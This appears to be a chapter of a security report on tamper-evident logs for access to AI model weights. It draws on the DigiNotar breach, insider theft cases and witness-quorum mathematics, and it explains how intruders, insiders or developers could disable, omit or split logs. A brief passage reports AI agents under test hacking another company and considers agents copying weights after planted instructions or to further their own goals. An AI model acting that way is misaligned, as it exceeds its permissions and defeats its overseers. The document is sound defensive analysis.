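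The break-in at DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority whose failure prompted work on Certificate Transparency, is a well-documented case of an intruder interfering with logs. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, dates his entry through public web servers to 17 June 2011. He reached the protected network on 1 July and issued his first unauthorised certificate on 10 July. He compromised all eight servers that managed certificate authorities. Each kept its log on its own disk, where he had full administrative rights. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (2011), the interim report by Fox-IT's chief executive, Prins, explains that all the servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one account with a weak password gave access to all of them, and that there was no secure central log.

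The software signed its log files in blocks, and a DigiNotar employee checked the signatures for the investigators. Two files failed. One failure has an innocent explanation, because staff shut the machine down abruptly on 20 July when they found it issuing rogue certificates, and the usual closing entries are missing. All the other files passed, including those from the server that handled certificates for the Dutch government, so the interim report said that this server's log files were valid and showed no traces of deletion. The final report found that the server's log service had been off from 02:13 to 10:12 on 2 July, presumably because the intruder had stopped it. The signature check could not detect this because there were no entries from those eight hours to check.

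The intruder also deleted records from DigiNotar's certificate databases. Attackers later used the rogue google.com certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file that investigators recovered. DigiNotar noticed the first rogue certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automated test that compared the certificates issued with back-office records, which the intruder had not altered to match.

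Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not verify the true total. Its investigators could draw only tentative conclusions from suspicious log entries, and none from the absence of such entries. For 198 of the 531, they had a log entry but no certificate. The log did not record serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke certificates individually, so the company had to change its system to reject every certificate not on a list of known valid ones.

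If outside checkpoints and an off-site copy had been running before 1 July, they would have shown which older entries the intruder changed and preserved the original contents. They would not have kept him out, and the eight-hour gap would have remained because the log service wrote nothing during that time.

### The intruder who switches the log off

An intruder can switch the log off more easily than edit it, and doing so requires no keys. Consistency proofs don't reveal this, since a log that has stopped growing still contains all its earlier entries. The developer needs a way to detect missing entries.

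Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries. Each machine that handles weights should number its entries before sending them to the log. If the log has entries 118, 119 and 121 from machine 7, then 120 is missing, whether the intruder intercepted it or the network lost it. The gap is visible only once a later entry arrives. If the machine sends nothing after 119, the sequence looks complete.

To expose gaps in the log, every machine should write a "still running" entry at a fixed interval, even when nobody has touched the weights. With one entry a minute, the gap on the DigiNotar server would have left about 480 missing entries, and the alarm could have come within minutes. Regular entries also help show whether a machine with no recorded activity was really idle. Fox-IT found no activity between 16 June and 11 July in the log of another DigiNotar server, used for a taxi-driver registration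 project. Because nothing on that server wrote entries automatically, investigators could not tell whether it had been idle. They later found 24 serial numbers there that matched no known certificate, though a software error could have produced them.

Whoever watches for these entries must also be out of the intruder's reach, or the intruder would silence the alarm along with the log. The holder of the off-site copy can keep this watch. A witness can do a simpler check without reading any entries. Regular entries guarantee that the log grows between checkpoints, so the witness can report a log that stops growing or stops sending checkpoints. The alarm has to work outside business hours, when 79% of the data thefts in Sophos' cases took place.

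An intruder who controls a machine completely can forge its "still running" entries and leave out only the access they want to hide. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests putting the recorder inside protected hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. The paper leaves this to future work and acknowledges that somebody could still compromise the hardware's key. Regular entries therefore catch intruders who stop a log and make more work for the others.

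Planned restarts and power failures will also trigger the alarm. Machines should record when they stop and start, and somebody should compare each gap with the maintenance schedule.

### How often intruders do this

Sophos' *It takes two* (2025), based on 413 incidents the company handled in 2024, found logs missing in 47% of cases. Attackers had cleared them in 17%, they were unavailable to the analysts in 20%, and the victim had not kept them long enough in 7%. The Windows tool that attackers often use to clear logs creates an entry recording that they were cleared, which is more useful if it is copied off the machine.

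Earlier Sophos cases, from January 2022 to mid-2023, suggest a higher rate. According to Newsline's *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped-Out Logs in 82% of Attacks with Missing Telemetry*, logs were missing in nearly 42% of cases, and attackers had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those, or about a third of all cases. The difference does not show that attackers now delete logs less often, because the 2024 figures also include customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Those customers had missing logs in 39% of cases, compared with 66% among the others.

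Sophos' 2026 report ranks missing logs second among its miscellaneous findings, between weak login protection (59% of cases) and unprotected systems (29%), but gives no percentage for logs that intruders cleared. The most common reason for missing logs was still that they were unavailable, and cases in which the victim had discarded them too soon had doubled. Some firewalls kept logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours, by default.

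About 84% of the organisations in both Sophos reports had fewer than 1,000 employees, and many of the attackers wanted ransom, so the reports' figures are a poor guide to how often a state stealing weights would edit a log. They do suggest that a developer is at least as likely to lose its log through its own neglect as through an intruder, and an off-site copy kept for years protects against both.

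### Who should witness, and what the entries need

The developer is honest in this case, so it can choose its own witnesses, including friendly ones such as a business partner, an insurer or a sister company. Even a witness that would cover up for the developer if asked will do, because the developer has no reason to ask. The only requirement is that the intruder can't also get into the witness's system. A second server in the developer's own building may not qualify if the same administrator account opens both servers, but a modest machine at another company may.

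Schneier and Kelsey describe a version in which each machine sends its latest chained hash to a peer, which records it in its own log. An intruder who wants to rewrite one machine's log undetected must then change the peer's log too. This helps only if the intruder doesn't control both machines. Exchanging hashes among DigiNotar's eight servers would not have helped, because the intruder controlled all of them. Schneier and Kelsey also want to hide the peers' identities, so that an attacker who compromises one machine can't learn from it which to attack next. A developer could take a similar precaution by not storing passwords for its witnesses' systems on the log server.

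One witness beyond the intruder's reach is enough to reveal an edit, but several are better in case one is offline or the intruder breaks into it. The security team should fetch checkpoints directly from the witnesses. If the team gets them through the log server, the intruder may show it an old checkpoint that matches what remains in the log.

To serve this purpose, an entry needs four things: the machine's identity, the machine's own sequence number, the time, and the object touched, meaning the exact file of weights or the decryption key. The machine should preferably sign the entry with its own key, so that an intruder on the log server can't invent entries for machines he hasn't reached. Investigators can compare the entry's time with the times of the cosignatures before and after it. If the entry doesn't identify the object, they could face the same problem as with DigiNotar's missing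 serial numbers. A hash of the weight file lets anyone with a copy of the file confirm which version the entry refers to, whereas an internal nickname for the model has the same weakness as the internal ticket number mentioned earlier.

### When the log has been changed

If the evidence points to an outside intruder, regulators and partners should treat the developer as a victim, because penalties for every failed proof would give an honest developer a reason to keep quiet. In return, the developer should hand over the evidence that supports its account, since a dishonest developer could also blame an intruder.

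The developer's priority is to preserve evidence. It should cut the log server's access to the off-site copy, ask the witnesses to keep every checkpoint they hold, including any they rejected, and image the affected disks before anyone repairs them. At DigiNotar, Fox-IT made about 400 images of 265 systems. Investigators can then compare the off-site copy with the live log entry by entry. The differences are good evidence of what the intruder wanted to hide, though he may have altered some entries as a distraction.

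The developer should then assume that the intruder has stolen all the weights he could have reached since the earliest sign of him anywhere in its systems. It can't infer from a clean stretch of the log that he took nothing, for the reason Fox-IT gave about DigiNotar. Nobody could rely any longer on certificates from the authorities that DigiNotar's intruder might have misused, so standards required DigiNotar to revoke all those certificates. The developer can't revoke stolen weights, but it can replace the decryption keys to protect the copies its intruder hasn't yet opened, issue a new signing key for the log, and rebuild the compromised machines from clean backups.

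It should also tell the authorities and any partner that holds a copy, without waiting for the investigation to finish. DigiNotar's staff found rogue certificates on 19 July and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the incident. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the government. The google.com certificate became public only on 28 August, after a Gmail user asked on a support forum about a browser warning. DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police on 5 September, 48 days after its staff first noticed it.

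## The insider who abuses granted access

An insider can steal weights without breaking in or forging a log entry. Suppose a researcher asks for a model's weights to run an evaluation. A colleague approves the request, the system releases the weights and logs the release correctly, and the researcher makes a copy for a competitor. The log is intact and every entry in it is true, including the one for the release that made the theft possible.

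Every witness cosigns the checkpoint that covers the log entry for this access, but adding witnesses wouldn't help find the theft, because none of them reads the entries. The cosignatures only prevent the researcher, or a friend who administers the log server, from removing the entry unnoticed. To find the theft, a reviewer has to read the entry and compare it with the approval behind it.

### Three cases at AI companies

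The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. A 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000 files, or about three a day, which is easy to miss among an engineer's ordinary work. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, a lawyer's commentary on the trial, notes that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools. Prosecutors indicated that Google noticed unusual activity and reported it, but he was arrested only in March 2024, almost two years after the first upload, and a log has to keep its entries at least that long to be useful.

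The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Ding. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven such counts and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the evidence could not establish that Ding knew or intended at the time of the uploads that they would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him on the remaining counts to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

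In the second case, Elon Musk's company xAI has sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot. SC Media's commentary *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* repeats reports that he deleted logs to hide his actions. Li denies wrongdoing. The suit was still pending in June 2026, when CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reported the dismissal of a related suit accusing OpenAI of obtaining xAI's secrets while recruiting Li. The judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to reveal anything confidential or knew that he might have. If Li did delete logs, he must have been able to reach them, and outside checkpoints and an off-site copy are meant for that situation.

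In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI's staff found the device behind a television on 30 September, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026). Prosecutors later said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. Many of the recordings may discuss trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He is charged only with intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. In November prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets, though one of them told the court days later that his computer held trade-secret material.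 On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

None of these cases is a known theft of weights. Ding took information about chips, networks and the software that coordinates them. xAI's lawsuits concern confidential information about Grok, including source code. OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, and a weight-access log would not have recorded a microphone behind a television.

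Weights have leaked through someone with legitimate access. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model online that the French company Mistral recognised as its own. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. In a case like this, the developer's log would correctly record the transfer to the customer but not the leak, which happened in someone else's systems. A developer that wants to trace such leaks has to require its partners to keep logs too.

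### Researchers, administrators, accomplices and software

How well the log exposes an insider depends on what his job lets him do. An ordinary researcher is the easiest to expose. He can open the weights but can't change how the system records his access, so he can lie only about his purpose.

A log administrator may have no permission to open the weights, but he maintains the machine that records who does. Witnesses will detect if he edits an old entry, but not if he filters out a new one before it reaches the tree. A gap in the sending machine's sequence numbers may reveal the missing entry. Less conspicuously, he could raise the alarm threshold from one terabyte to three the evening before an accomplice copies the weights. A developer should require two people to change the alarm rules, record each change where the administrator can't edit it, and never give the same person both access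 to the weights and control of the log.

The main defence against a single dishonest employee is dual authorization, the two-person approval that the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires for sensitive operations on weights. Both people should sign the same request with their own keys, and the system that holds the decryption key should check both signatures against that request before releasing the key. Otherwise the requester could show his colleague a request for one cluster and send the system a different request for a machine he controls.

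Dual authorization fails if the two people involved are working together, and the log entry will show nothing wrong. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that a grand jury indicted three engineers on charges that include conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The alleged conspiracy did not involve weights, but a similar group might include an approver.

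A developer can make collusion harder by choosing the approver at random. If 40 people are eligible and the thief has one accomplice among them, each request has a 1 in 40 chance of reaching the accomplice. But the thief could withdraw any request that goes to somebody honest and try again. After 28 attempts, the chance that at least one has reached the accomplice is 1 − (39/40)^28, or about 51%. A log of only completed accesses would not show the failed attempts, so the developer should also record refused and withdrawn requests and have a reviewer look for people who make many of them.

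Many accesses will be automated. A scheduled job may load the same model every night under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than an employee. Anyone who can edit the job can use its access, so the log needs to identify both the job and who last changed it.

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, are harder still to investigate. The SL5 draft treats them as a distinct form of insider threat. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent chooses its own steps and may take one that nobody requested. In the summer of 2026, The Indian Express reports, OpenAI agents undergoing tests hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. An agent with permission to load weights could copy them because an employee told it to, because an outsider planted instructions in a document it read, or because it treated the copy as a step towards its goal. The log entry would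 be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, investigators need the agent's instructions, the version of the model it ran on and a record of its actions that the agent did not write itself.

An agent should not be the second approver for another agent running on the same model. Two copies may share a flaw, and a text that misleads one may well mislead the other. For sensitive operations, at least one approver should be a person, who can also answer for the decision.

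Employees can also use AI agents to find information. Alfozan used one for about a month to look up meeting rooms and their calendars, according to the FBI complaint. The Indian Express reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The size of this codebase may once have deterred thieves, but agents can now search it. OpenAI says that the codebase does not contain model weights and that OpenAI keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

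### Comparing an entry with its approval

An entry that records only an account, a file and a time would allow a reviewer to reconstruct a theft after the fact, but not to recognise one. He needs to know who was behind the account, what that person wanted the weights for, who approved it, how much the system read and where the data went. With these fields he can compare an access with its approval line by line:

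```
                 Approval 311                Entry 20,417
person           employee 208                employee 208, through

service account eval-3
second approver  employee 95                 employee 95
purpose          evaluation 17               evaluation 17
object           model M, version 6          model M, version 6
amount           up to 2 TB                  1.9 TB
destination      cluster B                   cluster B
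time             3 to 5 March                4 March, 14:02
```

Entry 20,417 matches the approval on every line. Suppose entry 20,460 is identical except for the time, 19:40 on the same day. It also matches on its own, but the two accesses total 3.8 terabytes, nearly twice what the approval allows. The reviewer's software therefore has to add up everything read under an approval. If the second load has an innocent explanation, such as a crash that forced the researcher to start again, the cluster's records should confirm it.

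These fields should come from different sources. The requester states the purpose, because nobody else knows it. The storage system should count the bytes, and the network or the receiving machine should report the destination, because a thief could falsely enter "cluster B". Even a correct destination records only where the weights went first. If the researcher then copies them out of cluster B's memory, the log will not show it unless cluster B also reports accesses, though the destination tells investigators where to look.

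A log entry that names an employee proves only that somebody used that employee's credentials. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be working from the office. In July 2026, according to The Indian Express, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems. Requiring employees to touch a physical security key for each request makes impersonation harder, and travel and building records can provide a further check. If an account opens the weights from a desk in California while its owner is in Beijing, either somebody else is using it or one of the records is wrong.

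Stealing weights leaves a larger trace than stealing documents. Ding's files were small enough to pass unnoticed one at a time, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. But size is of limited help in detecting theft, because honest researchers also load the whole model, and a theft of the full weights may look exactly like an evaluation.

### Twenty reads among 1.8 million

Software has to choose which entries a reviewer sees, because he can't read thousands a day. Suppose that a developer's systems read weight files 5,000 times a day and that the software wrongly flags one honest read in a thousand as suspicious. An insider then copies a model stored in 20 files, using one read for each, and the software flags each of those reads with probability 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative, but they lead to a general problem:

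```
false alarms in a year       5,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 1,825
chance of at least one       1 − 0.7^20          = 99.9%
  alarm from the theft
expected alarms from theft   20 × 0.3            = 6
share of all alarms          6 / (1,825 + 6)     = 0.3%
```

The software is almost certain to flag the theft, but the reviewer will see about 300 false alarms for every real one. When thefts are rare, nearly all alarms are false even if the software is accurate, which is known as the base-rate problem. The volume is manageable, at about five alarms a day, but a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds in a row will expect the next to be false too.

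The reviewer's judgement matters more than the software's. If he recognises half of the real alarms he sees, he has a 96% chance of catching the thief (1 − 0.85^20). If he recognises one in ten, the chance falls to 46%. These figures overstate his chances because they assume he judges each alarm independently. Once he accepts "I was running evaluations" as an explanation for the first, he'll probably accept it for the other five.

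Matching entries to approvals reduces false alarms because the reviewer no longer has to guess what is unusual. An honest read should fail the match only through a slip, such as a request that expired an hour earlier. If this happens once in 10,000 reads, the reviewer gets about 183 false alarms a year instead of 1,825. If the thief sends the weights somewhere that no approval covers, all 20 of his reads fail, and he accounts for about a tenth of the alarms. His alarms should also be hard to miss because they all come from one account, and if 200 accounts use the weights, an honest one produces only about one mismatch a year.

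A thief who stays within an approval produces no mismatches. The reviewer then depends on the software that looks for unusual reads, and counting its alarms for each account works better than judging them one by one. With 1,825 false alarms a year across 200 accounts, the average account has 0.76 a month. If they fall at random, an honest account has about a 1 in 130 chance of four or more in a given month, which makes about 18 false cases a year across all accounts. A thief who makes all 20 reads in the same month has an 89% chance of producing at least four alarms.

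| Method | False alarms or cases a year | What the theft produces | Theft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag unusual reads | 1,825 | About 6 alarms | 0.3% |
| Match to approvals, theft outside them | About 183 | 20 alarms | 10% |
| Match to approvals, theft within one | About 183 | Nothing | 0% |
| Four or more unusual reads from one account in a month | About 18 | One case, with 89% probability | 5% |

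Real alarms would not be spread so evenly. Before a product launch, a whole team may work at odd hours, which would raise the number of false cases. A patient thief could also stay below the threshold. If he spread his 20 reads over a year, as Ding spread his uploads, his account would end the year with about 15 alarms, compared with an average of 9. A few honest accounts would have as many as his.

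The better defence against this thief is a narrower approval. If evaluation 17 needs one load of one model on one cluster, the approval should permit exactly that, so that any additional read is a mismatch. But narrow approvals take time. If a person spent two minutes approving each of 5,000 reads a day, the work would occupy about 21 people full time. Developers will therefore need standing approvals for routine jobs, and a thief would prefer to hide behind one of those. Each standing approval should expire, and someone other than the job's owner should review it when it does.

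RAND's Security Level 3 report of August 2026 treats theft by insiders as a problem companies can start to address soon. RAND adapted the controls from the same US government catalogue that the SL5 draft uses, aimed them at 31 ways of stealing weights that it considers highly feasible, and designed them so that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. A developer can start comparing accesses with approvals before it has the buildings and chips described in the SL5 draft.

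### Who should read the entries

One or two witnesses outside the log administrator's control are enough for the cosignatures, and the developer may choose them. Reviewers are harder to choose. The suspect's manager knows the work best, but he may have approved the request himself, and a theft on his team would embarrass him. A reviewer outside the suspect's reporting line has less reason to ignore misuse but may not know whether evaluation 17 needs the whole model. The developer can have the project's leader list the models, machines and dates the work requires before it starts, and then have somebody in another department compare the log entries with that list.

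The second approver is also a witness in the ordinary sense. He can testify about what the requester told him, and his signature proves which text he approved. He should not report to the requester, who could pressure him, or owe the requester a favour. If two colleagues always approve each other's requests, a reviewer should ask why.

Reviewers are insiders too. The log shows them where the copies of the weights are, who can open them and when the system raises an alarm, which would help anyone planning a theft. Someone else should therefore check the reviewers' own accesses, and a developer may restrict which fields they see. If the head of security copies the weights, a reviewer on his staff needs a way to report it to someone senior to the head of security, such as a board member.

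The hash tree can't show whether a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but the company can test for it. A security officer could give the legal department a sealed note about a planned test, stage a read that looks unauthorised, and see whether the reviewer reports it. If he reports three of 12 such tests, the company can roughly estimate that it would miss three-quarters of real thefts. The tests should vary, since he may soon learn to recognise a standard one.

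### From a suspicion to a case

When an entry looks wrong, the reviewer should first consider innocent explanations, such as an expired approval, a crashed job or a colleague who borrowed an account. He should then check whether someone else, possibly an intruder, was using the suspect's credentials. He can do much of this without speaking to the suspect, using the identity system, building records and the second approver's signed request. Only a few people should know about the inquiry, and the suspect's manager and the log's administrator should not be told until the evidence has cleared them.

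Investigators of a document leak might leave the suspect's access in place to find out whom he works for. With weights, this is rarely worth the risk, because the developer can't recover any further copy he takes. The developer should suspend his access to the weights at once, and may be able to avoid alerting him by renewing his whole team's credentials at the same time. The rest of the investigation can still proceed quietly. At OpenAI, nine days passed between the discovery of the recording device and 9 October, when the company dismissed Alfozan and the FBI arrested him. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify the person responsible. If a developer does this, investigators should keep the underlying records, because a model's conclusion can't replace them in court.

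The evidence should include the suspicious entry, its inclusion proof, the cosigned checkpoint, both signatures on the approval and the records the reviewer compared with them. American courts already accept some evidence of this kind. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows records a business routinely makes at the time of an event, unless there is reason to distrust them, and Rule 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify a digital copy, typically by comparing hashes. Cosignatures would help rebut a defence claim that the company wrote the entry after the dispute began. They would not prove that the entry was true when written, so the employee's own signature on the request matters more.

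The log also can't show why an insider acted. The jury convicted Ding of taking trade secrets, and those convictions stand, but the evidence did not satisfy the judge that he knew at the time of the uploads that a foreign government would benefit. The dates, files and destinations in a weight-access log would support a trade-secrets charge, but prosecutors would have to find evidence of a foreign sponsor elsewhere, for example in the insider's messages, travel or business dealings. McConnell recommends that companies consider technical warnings together with behaviour such as undisclosed outside work, which may reveal such evidence earlier.

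Following that recommendation soon intrudes on employees' private lives, and the legal limits on this vary by country. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that courts should consider whether an employer told its staff in advance that it might monitor their communications, and whether a less intrusive method was available. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say when an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor staff. A log restricted to weight access is easier to defend than one that tracks everything employees do, because it records only their use of one very sensitive asset. The company should explain the log to employees before giving them access.

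In the base-rate example, an honest account sets off about nine false alarms a year, so a company that dismissed people after a single alarm would lose nearly everyone who works with the weights. The employee should be able to see the entries about him and answer them, and a person should make the decision. A company may also use its records against critics. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. They replied in a public letter that abrupt firings could undermine a culture in which researchers can raise safety concerns. The dispute did not involve a weight-access log, but employees who fear such a log may stop reporting problems, including suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

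Privacy law may also require a company to delete personal data that it no longer needs. A log that nobody can alter can still meet this requirement, because the tree needs only the hash of each entry. If the developer deletes the text of entry 20,417 and the random value that it added before hashing, every later proof will still work, but the developer will no longer be able to show what the entry said. It should therefore fix the deletion date in advance, set it several years after the access, and suspend deletion for any entry under investigation, since an insider who knew the date could otherwise wait for the evidence to be deleted.

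## The developer that misstates its own record

Intruders and insiders deceive the developer, while a developer that misstates its own custody record deceives the regulators and partners who rely on it. The developer runs the log, writes the entries and holds the key that signs the checkpoints. A regulator might have let the company keep a dangerous model on condition that the weights stay at three named sites, and a partner might have paid for the exclusive right to serve the model. Either would act differently if it learned of a copy at a fourth site.

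Suppose the developer sends that fourth copy to a data center abroad on 3 March. Nobody has broken into its systems, and everyone involved is following orders. Most of the defences against intruders and insiders fail because the developer controls them. It appoints both people who approve the transfer, employs the reviewer who reads the entry, and can order its staff to delete the off-site copy of the log.

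### Ways to hide a fourth copy

| Misstatement | What the developer does | Can witnesses catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting history | Logs the transfer as entry 480 and deletes the entry after witnesses have cosigned | Yes, because the next consistency proof fails |
| Split view | Keeps entry 480 in the version it shows the data center abroad, but not in the regulator's | Yes, if enough of them are honest |
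| Omission | Never writes the entry | No |
| False entry | Records the transfer as a routine backup at an approved site | No |
| Narrow definition | Counts only reads from its main storage as "access", and makes the copy from a backup | No |
| Another name | Registers the copy as a different model, or records it in a second log | No |

Rewriting the log and showing split views both require the developer to sign two contradictory checkpoints. With the other four methods, the entry is missing or false before any checkpoint covers it, so the log stays consistent and every later proof succeeds.

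A developer that defines narrowly what the log covers may not need to write a single false entry. It could leave out loads from a server's own disk, restorations from backup, versions saved halfway through training, or a compressed version that performs almost as well as the original. Each exclusion might have a plausible technical reason. The regulator or partner should therefore agree the definition with the developer in advance and have the developer record it as the log's first entry. Any later change would then need its own entry, and the developer could not claim afterwards that backups had never counted.

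Witnesses can't detect a second log because each cosignature covers only one. According to a message on Sigsum's mailing list, a cosignature identifies the log by its key. The witness claims, among other things, that it has seen a given tree published under that key and that, at the stated time, it had seen no newer one under the same key. A second log with its own key could have excellent witnesses and a perfect record, and the regulator would never hear of it. Hashes of the weight files don't solve the problem of renamed copies either, because the developer can change one of the model's billions of numbers very slightly, which gives the file a completely different hash but leaves the model's behavior the same.

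The developer might also wait until the regulator asks questions in June, then add an entry for the transfer and date it 3 March. Anyone who reads the entry can detect this from the cosignatures. If the checkpoint that witnesses cosigned on 31 May covers 9,000 entries and the transfer is entry 9,120, the developer added it at least 12 weeks late.

### Crosby and Wallach's untrusted logger

In the intruder's case, the machine was trustworthy until somebody took it over. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* instead assumes that the party running the log, which it calls the logger, is dishonest from the first entry. Clients send the logger events, and after each one the logger signs and publishes a commitment, the paper's term for a checkpoint. Auditors then ask the logger for inclusion and consistency proofs.

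A client must pass each commitment to the auditors as soon as it arrives. After that, the client can no longer help the logger remove the event. Auditors must also compare commitments from several clients, in case the logger has shown different clients different versions. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. Under these conditions, if two commitments pass the consistency check, no event covered by the older one can have different contents in the newer one.

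The guarantee also depends on what share of commitments the auditors check. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could save work by checking a random sample, since a logger that tampered regularly would almost certainly be caught. If they check one in 20, a logger that issues 100 false commitments has a 0.6% chance of escaping (0.95^100). But the developer with a fourth copy may need to give only one regulator one false checkpoint, and it would then escape 95% of the time. Auditors of a weight-access log should therefore check every checkpoint, which is practical because the proofs are small.

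Their model doesn't fit a weight-access log because they assume that clients submit events correctly. They acknowledge that a malicious client could insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can hide or change an event undetected once a client has inserted it correctly. This makes sense when the clients are separate organisations that share one logger and each want their own records kept. In a weight-access log, the clients are the servers that read and load the weights, and the developer usually owns both them and the log. It can program the servers not to report the transfer on 3 March, so the auditors would have no event to protect.

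A client outside the developer's control, such as a partner receiving a copy of the weights, can refuse the copy until the developer provides an inclusion proof, then immediately send the checkpoint to the other partners and the regulator. This makes Crosby and Wallach's assumption hold again for transfers to honest partners. It doesn't help with copies that stay inside the company, or with transfers to a data center abroad that also wants to keep them secret.

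Crosby and Wallach also offer a defence against a developer that keeps a true log but shows a regulator only part of it. A regulator who doesn't want to read thousands of entries may ask for a list of all transfers, and the developer could leave one out. In their method, each entry can carry a flag, here meaning "transfer", and every hash higher up the tree carries the flag if either of the two hashes below it does. Each parent hash covers the flags below it as well as the hashes. In the eight-entry tree shown earlier, if entry 5 is the only transfer, the developer sends entry 5 along with h6, h78 and h1234, all without flags. The regulator rebuilds the root, and because none of the three branches he hasn't seen carries a flag, he knows the list is complete.

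To hide a transfer at entry 3, the developer would have to remove the flag from a hash somewhere above it, and anyone who later checks a proof that passes through that point would notice. The flag could also be a number, since the method works with any fixed rule for combining two values. If it were a running count of copies made and destroyed, every checkpoint would commit the developer to a total that the regulator could compare with the custody record. But the developer sets the flags, so it can still mislabel a transfer when it writes the entry.

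### How many cosignatures rule out a split view

The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) acknowledges that a log can defeat auditing by showing different clients inconsistent views, so clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. A regulator can't trust the log that way when its operator is the suspect. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a reader can instead require a quorum, or minimum number, of cosignatures before trusting an inclusion proof.

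The size of the quorum determines how many dishonest witnesses the scheme can withstand. Let n be the number of witnesses, k the number of cosignatures that every reader requires, and d the number of dishonest witnesses. The developer has two conflicting checkpoints, one for the regulator and one for the partner, and needs k cosignatures on each. An honest witness will cosign at most one, since neither log extends the other, but a dishonest witness will cosign both.

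```
cosignatures from honest witnesses       n − d     at most one each
cosignatures from dishonest witnesses    2d        two each
available in total                       n + d
needed for both checkpoints              2k

both checkpoints can pass only if        2k ≤ n + d
```

Readers are safe if 2k is greater than n + d. Otherwise, the developer can succeed by sending each version to a different half of the honest witnesses.

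If a rule requires cosignatures from 5 of 8 witnesses, a developer needs 10 cosignatures to maintain a split view, five for each version of the log. An honest witness cosigns only one version, but a dishonest witness can cosign both. With one dishonest witness, at most 9 cosignatures are available, so the split view fails. With two, the developer can send one version to three of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining three, and both dishonest witnesses cosign both. Niels Möller, who worked out the condition on Sigsum's mailing list, used this case to warn that five honest witnesses are not enough for such a rule and showed that it takes seven.

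Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to cosign anything. The log then stalls unless the honest witnesses can reach the quorum on their own, so k can be at most n − d. Combining the two requirements gives the minimum number of witnesses:

```
no split view                  2k > n + d
no stalling                    k ≤ n − d,  so  2k ≤ 2n − 2d
both                           n + d < 2n − 2d
therefore                      n > 3d
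```

Withstanding one dishonest witness takes at least four witnesses, and withstanding two takes at least seven. With n witnesses, up to d of them dishonest, a quorum of n − d satisfies both requirements if n is greater than 3d. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, found the same limit for databases that keep signed records on several servers, some of which may misbehave. Their smallest safe quorum is (n + d + 1)/2, rounded up, which guarantees that any two quorums share at least one honest server.

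With eight witnesses, each possible quorum gives a different balance between the two dangers:

| Cosignatures required | Most witnesses that could cosign both versions without a split view succeeding | Most witnesses that could refuse without stalling the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 of 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 7 | 0 |

Requiring cosignatures from only 4 of 8 witnesses would fail even if every witness were honest, because the developer could send two versions of the log to different groups of four. A regulator who suspects the developer would prefer to require 7. The developer would prefer 5, especially if it withholds decryption keys until witnesses have cosigned, because a stalled log would then stop its work. Six is a reasonable compromise, since it withstands any two dishonest witnesses, whether they cosign conflicting versions or refuse to cosign.

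A higher quorum also makes it easier to identify witnesses that helped the developer. When six of eight witnesses must sign, any two groups of six have at least four members in common. If a split view succeeds and both versions later surface, their cosignatures will identify at least four witnesses that endorsed both.

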